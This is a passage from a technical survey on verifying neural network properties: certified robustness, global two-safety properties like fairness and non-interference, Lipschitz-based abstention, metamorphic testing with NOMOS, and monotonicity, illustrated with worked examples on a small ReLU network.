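Some methods calculate a safe radius instead of testing one chosen by the user. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls a classifier certifiable if a program can return, for any input, a radius above zero within which the decision provably stays the same. Such a radius is easy to calculate for g because, anywhere in the square, the output changes by at most 2t if neither input changes by more than t. Since g = 0.3 at (0.6, 0.2), no change smaller than 0.15 can bring g to 0. Robustness also ends at exactly 0.15, since g reaches 0 when x2 reaches 0.35. A looser bound than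 2t would guarantee a radius smaller than the true one.

Harder regions contain ReLUs that are active in one part and inactive in another. An example is the region of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0.1), an input where g = 0.5. In this region, x1 runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and x2 runs from 0 to 0.3 because inputs can't be negative. The first ReLU never receives a negative number. The second receives z = x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is between −0.2 and 0.5, so it could be in either state.

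Interval propagation gives a lower bound of −0.3. A tighter method replaces the second ReLU with the line (5/7)·(z + 0.2), which is never below the ReLU in this range. Because g subtracts this ReLU, overestimating it gives a valid lower bound on g. The whole formula is now linear, and its minimum over the region is about −0.014, so the method narrowly fails to prove the property.

Branch and bound then splits the region at z = 0. Where z is at most 0, the second ReLU is inactive and g = x1 − x2 + 0.2, which is at least 0.2. Where z is above 0, g = 0.7 − 2·x2, which is at least 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so the network accepts every input in the region.

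On a large network, the tool repeats these steps until it has decided every part, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that the leading tools have converged on fast bounds, computed by passing pairs of linear expressions through the network.

### Training networks that a verifier can handle

Ordinary training rarely produces networks with this property. In the experiments by Casadio and colleagues, the verifier proved classification robustness for at most 1.5% of images when the networks had no special training. To make networks more robust, developers have to change what training minimises. Ideally, they would minimise the worst loss that any input in the region can cause, but calculating that loss is as hard as verification, so developers use two approximations instead.

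Adversarial training underestimates the worst loss. For each example, an attack searches the region for a damaging input, and the network trains on whatever the attack finds. Certified training overestimates the worst loss by calculating it from bounds such as those of interval propagation. Recent methods mix the two:

loss = (1 − α) · (loss on the input the attack finds) + α · (loss calculated from interval bounds)

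Surprisingly, the loosest bounds work best during training. De Palma explains that they change more smoothly with the weights, which makes them easier to optimise. Verification after training uses tight bounds and branch-and-bound search.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report some of the best results so far. They first train a "teacher" network by adversarial training. They then train a "student" network of the same design to reproduce the teacher's outputs even on attacked inputs, while the interval term makes the student easier to verify. The table gives their results on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet). Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a verifier proves that the network chooses the correct class throughout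 the region.

| Images | Radius | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

At these radii, the problem is nearly solved for digits but not for photographs. On CIFAR-10, provable robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by almost 20 percentage points at the larger radius. A specialised architecture called SortNet, which limits how fast its outputs can change, does better at that radius, with a certified accuracy of 40.39%. On a version of the large ImageNet collection with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's method reaches an accuracy of 28.62% and a certified accuracy of 14.12% at a radius of 1/255.

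The teachers resist attacks better than the students in most of these settings, but verifiers can prove very little about them. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a strong set of attacks failed on 72% of images for the teacher and 68% for the student. Melis and colleagues found a certified accuracy of about zero for every teacher, but tested only ten images for each. De Palma tested similar teachers on 500 images each and found certified accuracies of 1.2% and 0% on CIFAR-10, 0% on the reduced ImageNet and 17.4% on TinyImageNet. For the CIFAR-10 student at 2/255, the attacks failed but the verifier found no proof on only about 3% of images, so a better verifier could add little to its certified accuracy. Most of the shortfall comes from images that the network gets wrong, with or without an attack.

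### Robust and useless

A network that gives every input the same answer is locally robust everywhere, at any radius. If the property also requires the correct label, this network passes only on inputs from the class it always predicts. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 1,135 show the digit 1, so a network that always answers "1" has a certified accuracy of 11.35% at every radius, even those too large for any useful network to pass. Researchers report ordinary accuracy alongside certified accuracy partly for this reason.

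It is easy to spot a network that always gives the same answer, but harder to notice one that ignores a single difference that matters, because a robustness proof treats ignoring that difference as robustness.

### When the region reaches another class

A radius can be so large that no network can satisfy the property. The four examples for g in the previous section included one to accept, (0.6, 0.2), and one to reject, (0.5, 0.5). At a radius of 0.2, the input (0.6, 0.4) lies in the regions around both examples, so the property requires the network to both accept and reject it. Every classifier fails for at least one of the two examples, so g's failure at this radius is not evidence that g is a bad network.

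The regions around real images may also contain inputs that belong to another class, even if no example in the data set shows this. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a small change alters what the picture shows but not the network's decision. In an ordinary adversarial example, the decision changes although the picture still shows the same thing.

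A program made one set of images. For each of 100 test images, it searched the data set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used that image to alter the original within the permitted radius. One of the researchers made a second set of 50 by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

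| Changed images | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| Program, radius 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, radius 0.3 | 26% |
| Program, radius 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, radius 0.4 | 88% |

The researchers also ran a network that another group had proved robust at a radius of 0.4, with a certified accuracy of 87%. On the program's 100 images at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its output matched the people's labels on only 63%. On the handmade images, it matched their labels on 12%. The proof was correct, but it established the wrong property for these images.

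Training for robustness seems to make this kind of error more common. Among the program's images at a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of those they had relabelled, while a network adversarially trained at that radius agreed on none. This comparison rests on few images because most of the program's attempts at 0.3 failed.

The experiment is a strong argument against large radii but a weaker one against small radii. A radius of 0.4 lets each pixel change by 40% of the range from black to white, which is enough for someone with an image editor to redraw a digit. The largest radius for MNIST in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which noise of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. That is about three times the larger radius in the certified training results.

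A developer could also give each example its own radius, such as just under half the distance to the nearest example with a different label. This would set the limit at 0.15 for (0.6, 0.2) and at 0.25 for another accepted example, (1, 0). This method removes every contradiction between the examples, but it would not have excluded the altered digits, because they were not in the data set. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain them, since its images are all centred and cleaned up. To find the safe radius for a picture, somebody has to judge how far it can change before it no longer shows the same thing.

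A better distance would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. Suppose a distance always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Finding the closest of ten labelled digits, one from each class, would then classify any new picture correctly. Choosing a distance therefore brings back the difficulty that local robustness seemed to avoid, which is that nobody can write down what makes a picture a 3.

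### Changes that the usual distances miss

Local robustness defined with the usual distances also leaves out many harmless changes. If a white digit on a black background moves one pixel to the right, nobody would read it differently, but some pixels at its edge may go from black to white. The ℓ∞ distance is then 1, the largest possible, so no useful radius includes the shift.

Researchers can deal with this by defining the region through the transformation. The precondition might select every rotation of x0 by up to five degrees. The angle is then the only unknown, and the verifier has to compute how each pixel can vary with it. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) applies this approach to networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The property becomes more meaningful, but it also depends more on knowledge of the task, because somebody has to decide which transformations are harmless.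 For example, a 6 rotated slightly is still a 6, but a half turn makes it a 9.

Local robustness is a worse fit for text. A language network represents a sentence as a list of numbers, called an embedding, but most lists of numbers do not correspond to any sentence. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, point out that the region around a sentence's embedding may contain no other valid sentence. A correct proof of robustness for such a region may therefore cover no rewordings of the sentence.

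Flinkow and colleagues also doubt that regions with equal sides suit networks with only a few inputs, such as controllers. For an aircraft network, a single radius would tie the permitted change in distance to the permitted change in angle, for no physical reason. They recommend hyper-rectangles, which have separate lower and upper bounds for each input. A developer can use one to enclose a data point or to describe a class of situations, as the engineers of the ACAS Xu aircraft system did.

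### How much of the input space the proofs cover

Local robustness proofs would be more valuable if the regions they cover around known examples also contained the inputs a network receives later. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* by measuring the distances between MNIST images. In every class, even the two most similar images were significantly further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition. By their count, the regions around all the training images contained 0% of the test images.

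In one example, a test image of the digit 1 is 0.5294 away from the closest training image. But an adversarial example that the network classifies as an 8 is 0.2 away from that training image, so any region proved robust around the training image must extend less than halfway to the test image.

Better networks and larger radii can't close the gap for this test image, because reaching it takes a larger radius than any at which the property makes sense for the whole data set. At a radius of 0.5, the region around every image contains the same uniformly grey picture, with every pixel at 0.5, so local robustness would require the network to label that picture as every digit at once.

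Geng and colleagues call the practice of verifying regions around reference examples "data as specification". They conclude that it is the wrong approach and propose describing regions by which neurons are active instead. Their measurement is convincing within its limits, but ℓ∞ distance is a strict measure of similarity, since a single differing pixel can make two images maximally distant.

Like test accuracy, proofs around test images give only a statistical estimate for new inputs. If a verifier proves robustness for 65% of a large random sample, then about 65% of new images from the same source should also have correct and robust decisions, but nobody knows in advance which ones. A method that returns a safe radius for each input can partly identify them, because it can run on every new image as it arrives. It can prove that the decision is stable, which is useful against an attacker,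 but not that the decision is correct.

### Robustness as a necessary condition

Most of these objections are much weaker if robustness is only one requirement among several. Albarghouthi lists it as one desirable property alongside safety and consistency. A constant network satisfies the robustness requirement but can still fail another.

The case for requiring local robustness is strongest when nobody could notice the change to the input. If two pictures look identical to everyone and the task is to say what people see in them, the correct answer is the same for both. This holds for road signs, tumours and handwriting, without a definition of any of them. The argument supports radii such as 1/255 or 2/255 for photographs, but not a radius of 0.4 for digits. It has no obvious counterpart for a table of loan applications, because a person can see every difference in the table.

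Only a constant classifier can be locally robust around every input, however small the radius. Any other classifier's decision has to change somewhere between an input it accepts and one it rejects, so some pairs of very close inputs get different decisions. The network g, for example, accepts (0.6, 0.349) and rejects (0.6, 0.351). A developer who requires local robustness therefore has to choose the inputs around which to require it, and in practice these are the inputs in the data set.

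## Properties that compare any two inputs: global robustness, fairness and equivalence

Requiring robustness only around the inputs in a data set leaves the rest of the input space uncovered. At a radius of 0.1, the regions around g's four examples cover 13% of the square of possible inputs, so two networks could give the same outputs in those regions and different outputs everywhere else. For pictures, the covered share is close to zero. Boetius and Leue (2023) think it highly likely that a network in use will also receive real inputs unlike any known ones, although most of the uncovered pictures are noise that no camera would produce. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, they propose verifying properties that apply to the whole input space.

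A wrong answer is harder to define when there is no given input to compare with, because no single output is wrong by itself and only a pair of outputs can reveal a fault. Properties that cover unfamiliar inputs without describing the task are therefore mostly 2-safety properties.

### The main requirements on pairs

| Property | Pairs it covers | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Strict global robustness | any x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε | class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)) |
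| Global standard robustness | any x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ |
| Global Lipschitz bound | any x and x′ | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K·‖x − x′‖ |
| Individual fairness | any two people x and x′ | the outcomes differ by at most d(x, x′), a measure of how different the people are |
| Counterfactual fairness | x and a copy of x with the protected attribute swapped | class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)) |
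| Non-interference | any x and x′ with the same public inputs | f(x) = f(x′), whatever the secret inputs are |
| Equivalence of f and f′ | one input x, given to both networks | f(x) = f′(x) |

Monotonicity is another property of pairs. Equivalence differs from the rest in comparing two networks on one input.

Individual fairness means that similar people should get similar treatment. As Wurm (2026) points out in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, this is a Lipschitz condition, so methods for verifying robustness can check it too. Choosing d, the measure of how different two people are, is difficult because somebody has to decide how many years of work experience count as much as a given difference in income. A rejected applicant may dispute that decision.

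Wurm's version of counterfactual fairness compares two applications that differ only in the protected input, such as a person's recorded sex. The original definition, from Kusner and colleagues, is more demanding because it uses a causal model to estimate what would have happened to the same person in another group, including effects on inputs such as income. Boetius and Leue formalise a requirement similar to Wurm's, called dependency fairness, but consider it overly simplistic. A network that never receives a person's sex satisfies it automatically, but may still discriminate through inputs that correlate with sex, such as occupation.

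### The two-copy query

Most verifiers expect a property of single runs. Boetius and Leue show how to turn a property of pairs into one by building a larger network. Suppose the requirement is that g's outputs differ by at most 0.5 whenever two inputs are within 0.1 of each other. The construction then goes as follows:

1. The larger network receives four numbers: x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two shifts t1 and t2, each between −0.1 and 0.1.
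2. A small network ties the inputs together. It returns x = (x1, x2) and x′ = (x1 + t1, x2 + t2), moving any coordinate that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end.
3. One copy of g receives x and returns y. A second copy, with the same weights, receives x′ and returns y′.
4. Another small network computes s = 0.5 − |y − y′|, which is at least 0 exactly when the pair is acceptable.
5. The verifier tries to prove that s is at least 0 for all allowed values of the four numbers.

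For example, x = (0.6, 0.2) with the shifts 0 and 0.1 gives x′ = (0.6, 0.3). The outputs are 0.3 and 0.1, so s = 0.3 and the pair is acceptable.

The weights of the two small networks follow from the property, so the networks need no training. ReLUs can compute the necessary operations exactly; for example, max(a, b) equals ReLU(a − b) + b. The larger network therefore has its single-run property if and only if g has the property of pairs.

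Other requirements use the same overall design with different small networks. For a Lipschitz bound, the last network computes K·‖x − x′‖ − ‖y − y′‖, so it needs the inputs as well as the outputs. Dependency fairness needs one copy of f for each value of the sensitive attribute.

Boetius and Leue did not test the method, but they noted that α,β-CROWN, the tool that later won the 2026 competition, already accepted networks with this kind of structure.

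### What the verifier loses by bounding each copy separately

The query is easy to build, but a verifier may get loose bounds from it. Over the whole square, g ranges from −1.3 to 0.7. A verifier that bounds the two copies separately loses the information that their inputs are close, so it can prove only that the outputs differ by at most 2, even if it finds both ranges exactly. For inputs within 0.1 of each other, the true maximum difference is 0.2.

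A verifier can instead bound the difference between the copies, one layer at a time. If neither input changes by more than 0.1, then x1 − x2 changes by at most 0.2, and so does x1 + x2 − 0.5. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the two ReLUs contribute at most 0.2 each, and g changes by at most 0.4. This bound is twice the true maximum but small enough to prove that the change stays within the required 0.5.

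This loss of precision occurs even when the two copies receive the same input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two identical copies of a two-ReLU network. One ReLU may be active or inactive, so the verifier approximates it in each copy and adds an unknown error to each approximation. These errors don't cancel when the two results are subtracted, so the verifier can only bound the difference between −1 and 1. Tracking the difference from the start gives exactly 0.

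Branch and bound can also miss violations. A verifier might split the square at x1 = 0.5 and examine each half separately. If it only compares inputs from the same half, it skips every pair with one input on each side of the line and may "prove" a false property. TwoSafe, the tool Athavale and colleagues built, avoids this by letting the parts overlap slightly.

### Why strict global robustness is impossible

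Better bounds can't help with strict global robustness, because it requires local robustness around every input, which only a constant classifier can have. For example, suppose ε is 0.1. The network g accepts (0.6, 0.2) and rejects (0.5, 0.5). We can move from the first point to the second through (0.57, 0.3) and (0.53, 0.4), changing each coordinate by at most 0.1 at each step. Strict global robustness would require g to make the same decision at all four points, so g doesn't satisfy it.

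A smaller ε only means more steps. The same argument works on any connected input space, where such a walk can link any two inputs. The objection doesn't apply to global standard robustness or Lipschitz bounds, because they let the scores change gradually and cross the decision boundary.

If the input space isn't connected, the property can become trivial instead. When a form has only yes-or-no questions, coded as 0 and 1, any two different sets of answers are at an ℓ∞ distance of 1, so every classifier is strictly robust at a radius of 0.5. Most real applications mix categorical and numerical inputs. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier fairness verifiers that grouped inputs by their categorical values and compared only inputs in the same group. The property then required that numerical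 inputs never change the decision within a group, which is far too strict for most robustness questions.

Some definitions of fairness have the same problem. One common version compares pairs of people who differ in the sensitive attribute and by up to ε in everything else. A network that ignores the sensitive attribute can still violate this definition if two such people fall on either side of an income cut-off. Requiring all other inputs to be equal avoids this.

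### Exempting uncertain decisions

Athavale and colleagues proposed in 2024 to exempt inputs on which the network is unsure. For a confidence threshold κ, they require that

class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)) whenever ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and the confidence at x is above κ

A network that meets this requirement can still have decision boundaries, but its confidence must be at most κ at every input within ε of them. Fairness has the same form, with a condition that selects pairs of inputs that differ in a sensitive attribute.

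Their method gives a two-copy query to the verifier Marabou and approximates softmax with straight-line segments. They trained networks of up to 50 neurons on four data sets about people. On German Credit, which sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks, the verifier found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. It proved the other three networks robust at every threshold above 0.5, each within about 50 seconds.

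The German Credit result is probably weaker than it sounds. Athavale and colleagues describe the network as robust above a confidence threshold of 0.75 "for all input distances". If that includes inputs at opposite ends of the input space, one decision above that threshold would mean that every other input gets the same class. But the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network gives both answers. On that reading, no input has a confidence above 75%, so the proof covers no decisions.

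They acknowledge the general risk that a network with low confidence passes because there is nothing to check, and reply that such a network is undesirable anyway. But such a network is easy to produce. If a network gives two classes the scores 4 and 1, its confidence is about 95%. Dividing all its scores by ten lowers this confidence to 57% without changing any decision. A proof of this kind is therefore informative only if it is reported with the share of realistic inputs on which the network's confidence exceeds the threshold.

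The verifier found fairness violations in a network trained on COMPAS, a data set about the risk that criminal defendants reoffend. For gender, it found counterexamples at every confidence threshold. For ethnicity, it found counterexamples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99 and took almost three hours to prove fairness above 0.999. The softmax approximation can be wrong by about 0.17 with three classes, so the researchers also ran the network itself on a counterexample, which had an actual confidence of 96.9%. The network is therefore unfair for ethnicity below 96.9% confidence and fair above 99.9%, and the range between is unsettled.

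TwoSafe also checks a weaker version of robustness, which applies only when the network's confidence is above the threshold for both inputs. Like the relaxed robustness of Afzal and colleagues, it allows low-confidence decisions to change. Athavale and colleagues consider this acceptable if people review every low-confidence decision.

The table shows some of their results. The particle classifier comes from the CERN laboratory, ACAS Xu is the collision-avoidance system, and the activity classifier uses 561 measurements from wearable sensors. The time limit was two hours.

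| Network | ReLUs | ε | Threshold | One input confident | Both inputs confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | no answer | proved in 58 s |
| Particles | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved in 0.7 s | proved in 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | no answer | proved in 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved in 182 s | proved in 146 s |
| Activity | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved in 1.4 s | proved in 11 s |
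| Activity | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | no answer | counterexample in 11 s |
| Activity | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | no answer | proved in 11 s |

The counterexample for the activity network also refutes the stricter version, because one of its two inputs is enough to meet the stricter condition.

The researchers report that the 2024 method had been tried on networks with at most 15 ReLUs, so reaching 500 is a large advance. But a network with 500 ReLUs is still small, and an ε of 0.01 is only 0.5% of each sensor's range. The ACAS Xu proofs cover only one region, in which the intruder is slow and far away and the aircraft itself is fast. TwoSafe found no input in that region with a confidence above the threshold, so these proofs may be vacuous.

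### Lipschitz bounds and the option to abstain

A global Lipschitz bound gives a guarantee around every input, so there is no need to verify each region separately. For example, g outputs 0.3 at (0.6, 0.2) and has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in the ℓ∞ distance. Dividing 0.3 by 2 gives the safe radius of 0.15 found earlier.

For a network with several classes, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines the margin m(x) as the highest score minus the second highest. If every score changes by at most K times the change in the input, the margin shrinks by at most 2K times that change. The predicted class therefore stays the same for any input change smaller than m(x) / (2K). Once K is known, computing this guarantee takes no more computation than running the network once, as *Lipschitz Thinking* emphasises, whereas a branch-and-bound search may take minutes for each input.

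Computing K exactly is NP-hard, according to *LiST* (2026), so developers usually estimate it by multiplying the norms of the layers. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a difference. The first layer of g computes x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 − 0.5, each of which can change by 2t when the inputs change by t, so its norm is 2. The last layer subtracts one ReLU from the other and also has a norm of 2, while the ReLUs have a norm of 1. The product is 4, which is twice the true constant and certifies a radius of only 0.3 / 4 = 0.075.

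The product is too large because the worst cases of the two layers never occur together. To change x1 − x2 by 2t, the inputs have to move in opposite directions, and then x1 + x2 stays the same. The last layer could double the effect only if both quantities changed by 2t at once.

The choice of distance also matters. In Euclidean (straight-line) distance, both layers of g have a norm of √2, and the product of the norms, 2, equals the true constant. The two match because g's first layer stretches differences by the same factor in every direction. Some architectures exploit this by using only layers that preserve Euclidean distances.

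Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, used a Lipschitz bound to repair global robustness. Their GloRo Nets can abstain by returning an extra output that means "not robust here". A network abstains when the gap between its two highest scores is too small for the bound to rule out a change of decision. Any two inputs within ε of each other must get the same class unless the network abstains on at least one of them, so every decision boundary lies inside a strip where the network abstains.

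For g with a radius of 0.05, the true constant of 2 lets the network answer when its output is more than 0.1 away from zero, so it abstains on 13.5% of the square. With the looser constant of 4, the output must be more than 0.2 away from zero, and the network abstains on about 33%. Its decisions are equally stable in both cases, but the looser constant makes it abstain on more than twice as many inputs. A network that always abstains also satisfies the requirement, so developers must report how often the network answers correctly as well.

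Earlier researchers had concluded that global bounds were too loose to certify any useful radius. Leino and colleagues found that this was true of networks with standard training but not of GloRo Nets, which are trained using the bound. The bound was several orders of magnitude smaller for GloRo Nets than for standard networks. The largest local sensitivity found by searching was between 6% and 35% of the bound for GloRo Nets and close to 0% for standard networks. GloRo Nets even outperformed a method that computed separate local bounds for each input.

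The approach has since been applied to much larger networks than any verifier for pairs can handle. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, using layers that keep the Lipschitz constant at 1. At a radius of 1, certified accuracy was up to 8% higher than for earlier Lipschitz networks. But *LiST* reports that keeping the constant fixed often prevents a network from producing the large margins that certification needs.

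Lipschitz certificates also can't be gamed by dividing all scores by ten, because the margin and K both shrink by a factor of ten, which leaves the certified radius unchanged. But they share the main weakness of local robustness, which is that a proof is only as meaningful as the distance it uses.

### Secrets and copies

Non-interference, the security requirement that secret inputs have no effect on the output, can be defined without a distance. Wurm shows that checking it amounts to checking equivalence between two copies of the network that receive the same public inputs but different secrets. The network has the property exactly when the two copies always agree.

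Suppose x1 is secret in g. Changing the input from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.2) leaves the output at 0.3, so this test finds no violation. But the input (0.1, 0.2) gives 0.2, so g violates non-interference, even though the network accepts all three inputs.

Wurm argues that exact non-interference is the wrong requirement for a trained network. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, training will give it some influence, and even a negligible influence violates the property. Users want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret. Wurm's version of that requirement is harder to verify than the exact one. A simpler choice is to allow the outputs to differ by at most δ. This fits the usual two-copy query, but someone has to choose δ.

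Developers could also satisfy non-interference by deleting the secret input. As with deleting a sensitive attribute for fairness, the network may still be able to reconstruct the secret from the public inputs. Non-interference restricts how the network uses the secret input, but the output may still reveal information about the secret.

Equivalence is most useful when developers modify a network they already trust. They may remove weights to make it smaller, or replace its activations with polynomials so that it can run on encrypted data. The original network serves as the specification, so nobody has to describe the task. But an equivalent network also makes every mistake the original makes.

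Exact equality is usually too strict here as well, because removing weights tends to change the scores slightly. Requiring only the same decision is less strict, but if a decision boundary moves even a little, the two networks still disagree on the inputs between its old and new positions. A tolerance on the scores or an exemption for uncertain decisions deals with this, as it does for global robustness.

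### Testing expectations about pairs

People can often state requirements on pairs that are more specific than robustness or fairness. Christakis and colleagues designed a language called NOMOS for writing them. A NOMOS specification has a precondition on the inputs, a piece of Python code that runs the model, and a postcondition that compares the outputs. One specification for COMPAS works as follows:

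1. Take a defendant from the data.
2. Make a copy of the record with between one and ten more felonies, up to a total of 20.
3. Run the model on both records.
4. Require that the predicted risk for the copy is not lower than for the original.

The language can also express properties that compare more than two runs. One specification for a simulated moon lander compares ten games from a normal start with ten from an easier one, using the same random numbers in each pair. The lander must succeed at least as often from the easier start. This is a 20-safety property because it compares twenty runs.

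NOMOS translates each specification into a test program that generates random cases, but it does not prove that the specification holds. This technique, called metamorphic testing, does not require knowing any correct answer. For example, nobody has to say how risky a defendant really is, because the test checks only how the prediction changes when the defendant's record changes.

Christakis and colleagues wrote 32 specifications for models trained on seven data sets and ran 5,000 tests for each specification, repeating this with ten random seeds. They tested a neural network for every data set and, for two of them, also a decision tree, which is a model made of nested yes-or-no rules.

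| Data set | Specifications | Violated by the network | Violated by the decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| German Credit (loans) | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| MNIST (digits) | 1 | 1 | – |
| Spoken commands | 1 | 1 | – |
| Hotel reviews | 4 | 4 | – |
| Moon lander | 2 | 2 | – |
| Walking robot | 2 | 2 | – |

Of the 32 specifications, 26 were violated by at least one model. In an average of 620 of the 5,000 tests of the COMPAS network, adding misdemeanours lowered the predicted risk. The decision tree never made this mistake, although it was slightly less accurate overall (72% compared with 74%). The digit network was 98% accurate but still sometimes recognised a blurred digit and misread the sharp original.

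A model may pass a specification for reasons that have little to do with good behaviour. No model violated six of the specifications, but for four of those six, the models almost never used the input in question. Random testing can also miss rare faults. The COMPAS network violated one specification about prior offences only 0.5 times per 5,000 tests on average, so some of the ten repetitions found no violation.

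Some violations may also come from a doubtful specification. One of the hotel specifications requires that adding the negative comments from one review to another not make the result sound more positive. But a satisfied guest may write "nothing to complain about" in the space for negative comments, and adding that could reasonably make a review sound more positive. The specification about felonies is more convincing because it is clear which way a longer criminal record should change the prediction.

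The violations can also help with training. Christakis and colleagues trained ten moon landers in the normal way and ten with extra practice from the starting positions that had led to violations. For each pair of training runs, they compared the version with the fewest violations from each run. Extra practice led to fewer violations in eight of the ten pairs and to the same number in the other two.

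## Monotonicity: what it requires and where the requirement is right

To require that more felonies never lower a defendant's predicted risk, a developer has to name only an input and a direction. The requirement is a case of monotonicity. A function f is monotonically increasing in input j if

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever xj ≤ x′j and all other inputs are the same in x and x′

A network is monotonically decreasing in an input if raising that input alone never raises the output. For example, *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) requires a spam detector's score to fall or stay the same as a Twitter account gains followers. Both the increasing and decreasing definitions allow the output to stay constant, so a network that ignores an input is monotone in it.

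The words about the other inputs are essential. Boetius and Leue omit them from their printed definition, presumably by oversight, which makes it far too strict. Any two applicants with the same income would each have to score at least as high as the other, so their scores would have to be equal even if one of them was bankrupt.

### Several inputs, and decisions as well as scores

*Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022), a paper on credit scoring, extends the definition to a group of inputs. If some inputs in the group rise, none of them falls and everything outside the group stays fixed, the output must not fall. This ranks applicants by a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. An applicant who earns 40,000 and has ten years in a job ranks above one who earns 30,000 and has five. Neither can be ranked against an applicant who earns 50,000 and has two, so the property doesn't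 constrain how that applicant's score compares with theirs.

When each input can take any value in its range regardless of the others, a developer can check the inputs in the group one at a time. Any permitted change can be made as a series of changes to single inputs, so if none of those lowers the output, the whole change doesn't either.

The property can also apply to decisions. If "accept" counts as higher than "reject", a monotone score compared with a fixed threshold always gives a monotone decision. But a decision can be monotone even if the score is not. The small network g is an example:

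- With x2 at 0.2, raising x1 from 0.1 to 0.3 raises g from 0.2 to 0.3.
- With x2 at 0.4, raising x1 from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers g from 0.2 to −0.1.

The score is therefore not monotonic in x1, but the decision is monotonically decreasing, because raising x1 never turns a rejection into an acceptance. When x2 is at most 0.25, g is at least 0.2 and the network always accepts. When x2 is larger, g never rises with x1.

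When a network has one score per class, making each score monotone does not guarantee a monotone decision. Suppose a rise in some risk factor changes the score for "low risk" from 1 to 4 and the score for "high risk" from 2 to 3. Both scores have risen, but the decision has changed from high risk to low risk. To guarantee a monotone decision between two classes, the developer has to require that the difference between their scores be monotone. The classes also need an order, which exists for levels of risk but not for breeds of dog.

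### Correlation, causation and robustness

Monotonicity is easy to confuse with a positive correlation between an input and the output, but neither implies the other. Suppose a network scores applicants by their income minus twice their debt. With debt held fixed, the score rises with income. But if every applicant in the data owes exactly as much as they earn, the score equals minus their income, so richer applicants get lower scores. Conversely, an input and the output can be almost perfectly correlated even though some pair of inputs violates monotonicity.

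Monotonicity describes how a network's output changes when someone edits its input, so it is not a causal claim about what happens to a person whose circumstances change. For example, a health model's predicted risk may rise with the number of past hospital visits even if those visits improved the patients' health.

Monotonicity and robustness are independent. The function 1000·x is monotone, but a change of 0.01 in x moves the output by 10. A function whose output wavers up and down by a thousandth is very stable but not monotone. A constant function has both properties but is useless because its output doesn't depend on its input.

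Robustness also requires the developer to supply a distance and a radius, plus a trusted example for its local form, whereas monotonicity requires only the inputs and their directions. Monotonicity does not depend on the scale used for each input. Replacing income with its logarithm changes the distances between applicants but not their order, so the requirement stays the same.

### The argument for requiring it

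The case for requiring monotonicity in an input rests on three premises about the correct outputs:

1. Somebody knows the direction in which the correct output moves when the input rises.
2. The correct output moves that way when all the other inputs stay fixed.
3. It does so over the whole range of the input.

If these premises are true, any counterexample proves that the network has made a mistake. The correct output does not decrease from x to x′, but the network's output does, so at least one of the network's two outputs is wrong. We can conclude this without knowing which one is wrong or what the correct outputs are, but the premises are often doubtful.

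### Credit scoring: practice rather than law

Credit is the standard example, and some researchers say the law requires monotonicity there. Wurm writes that regulation requires it in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, but cites no rule.

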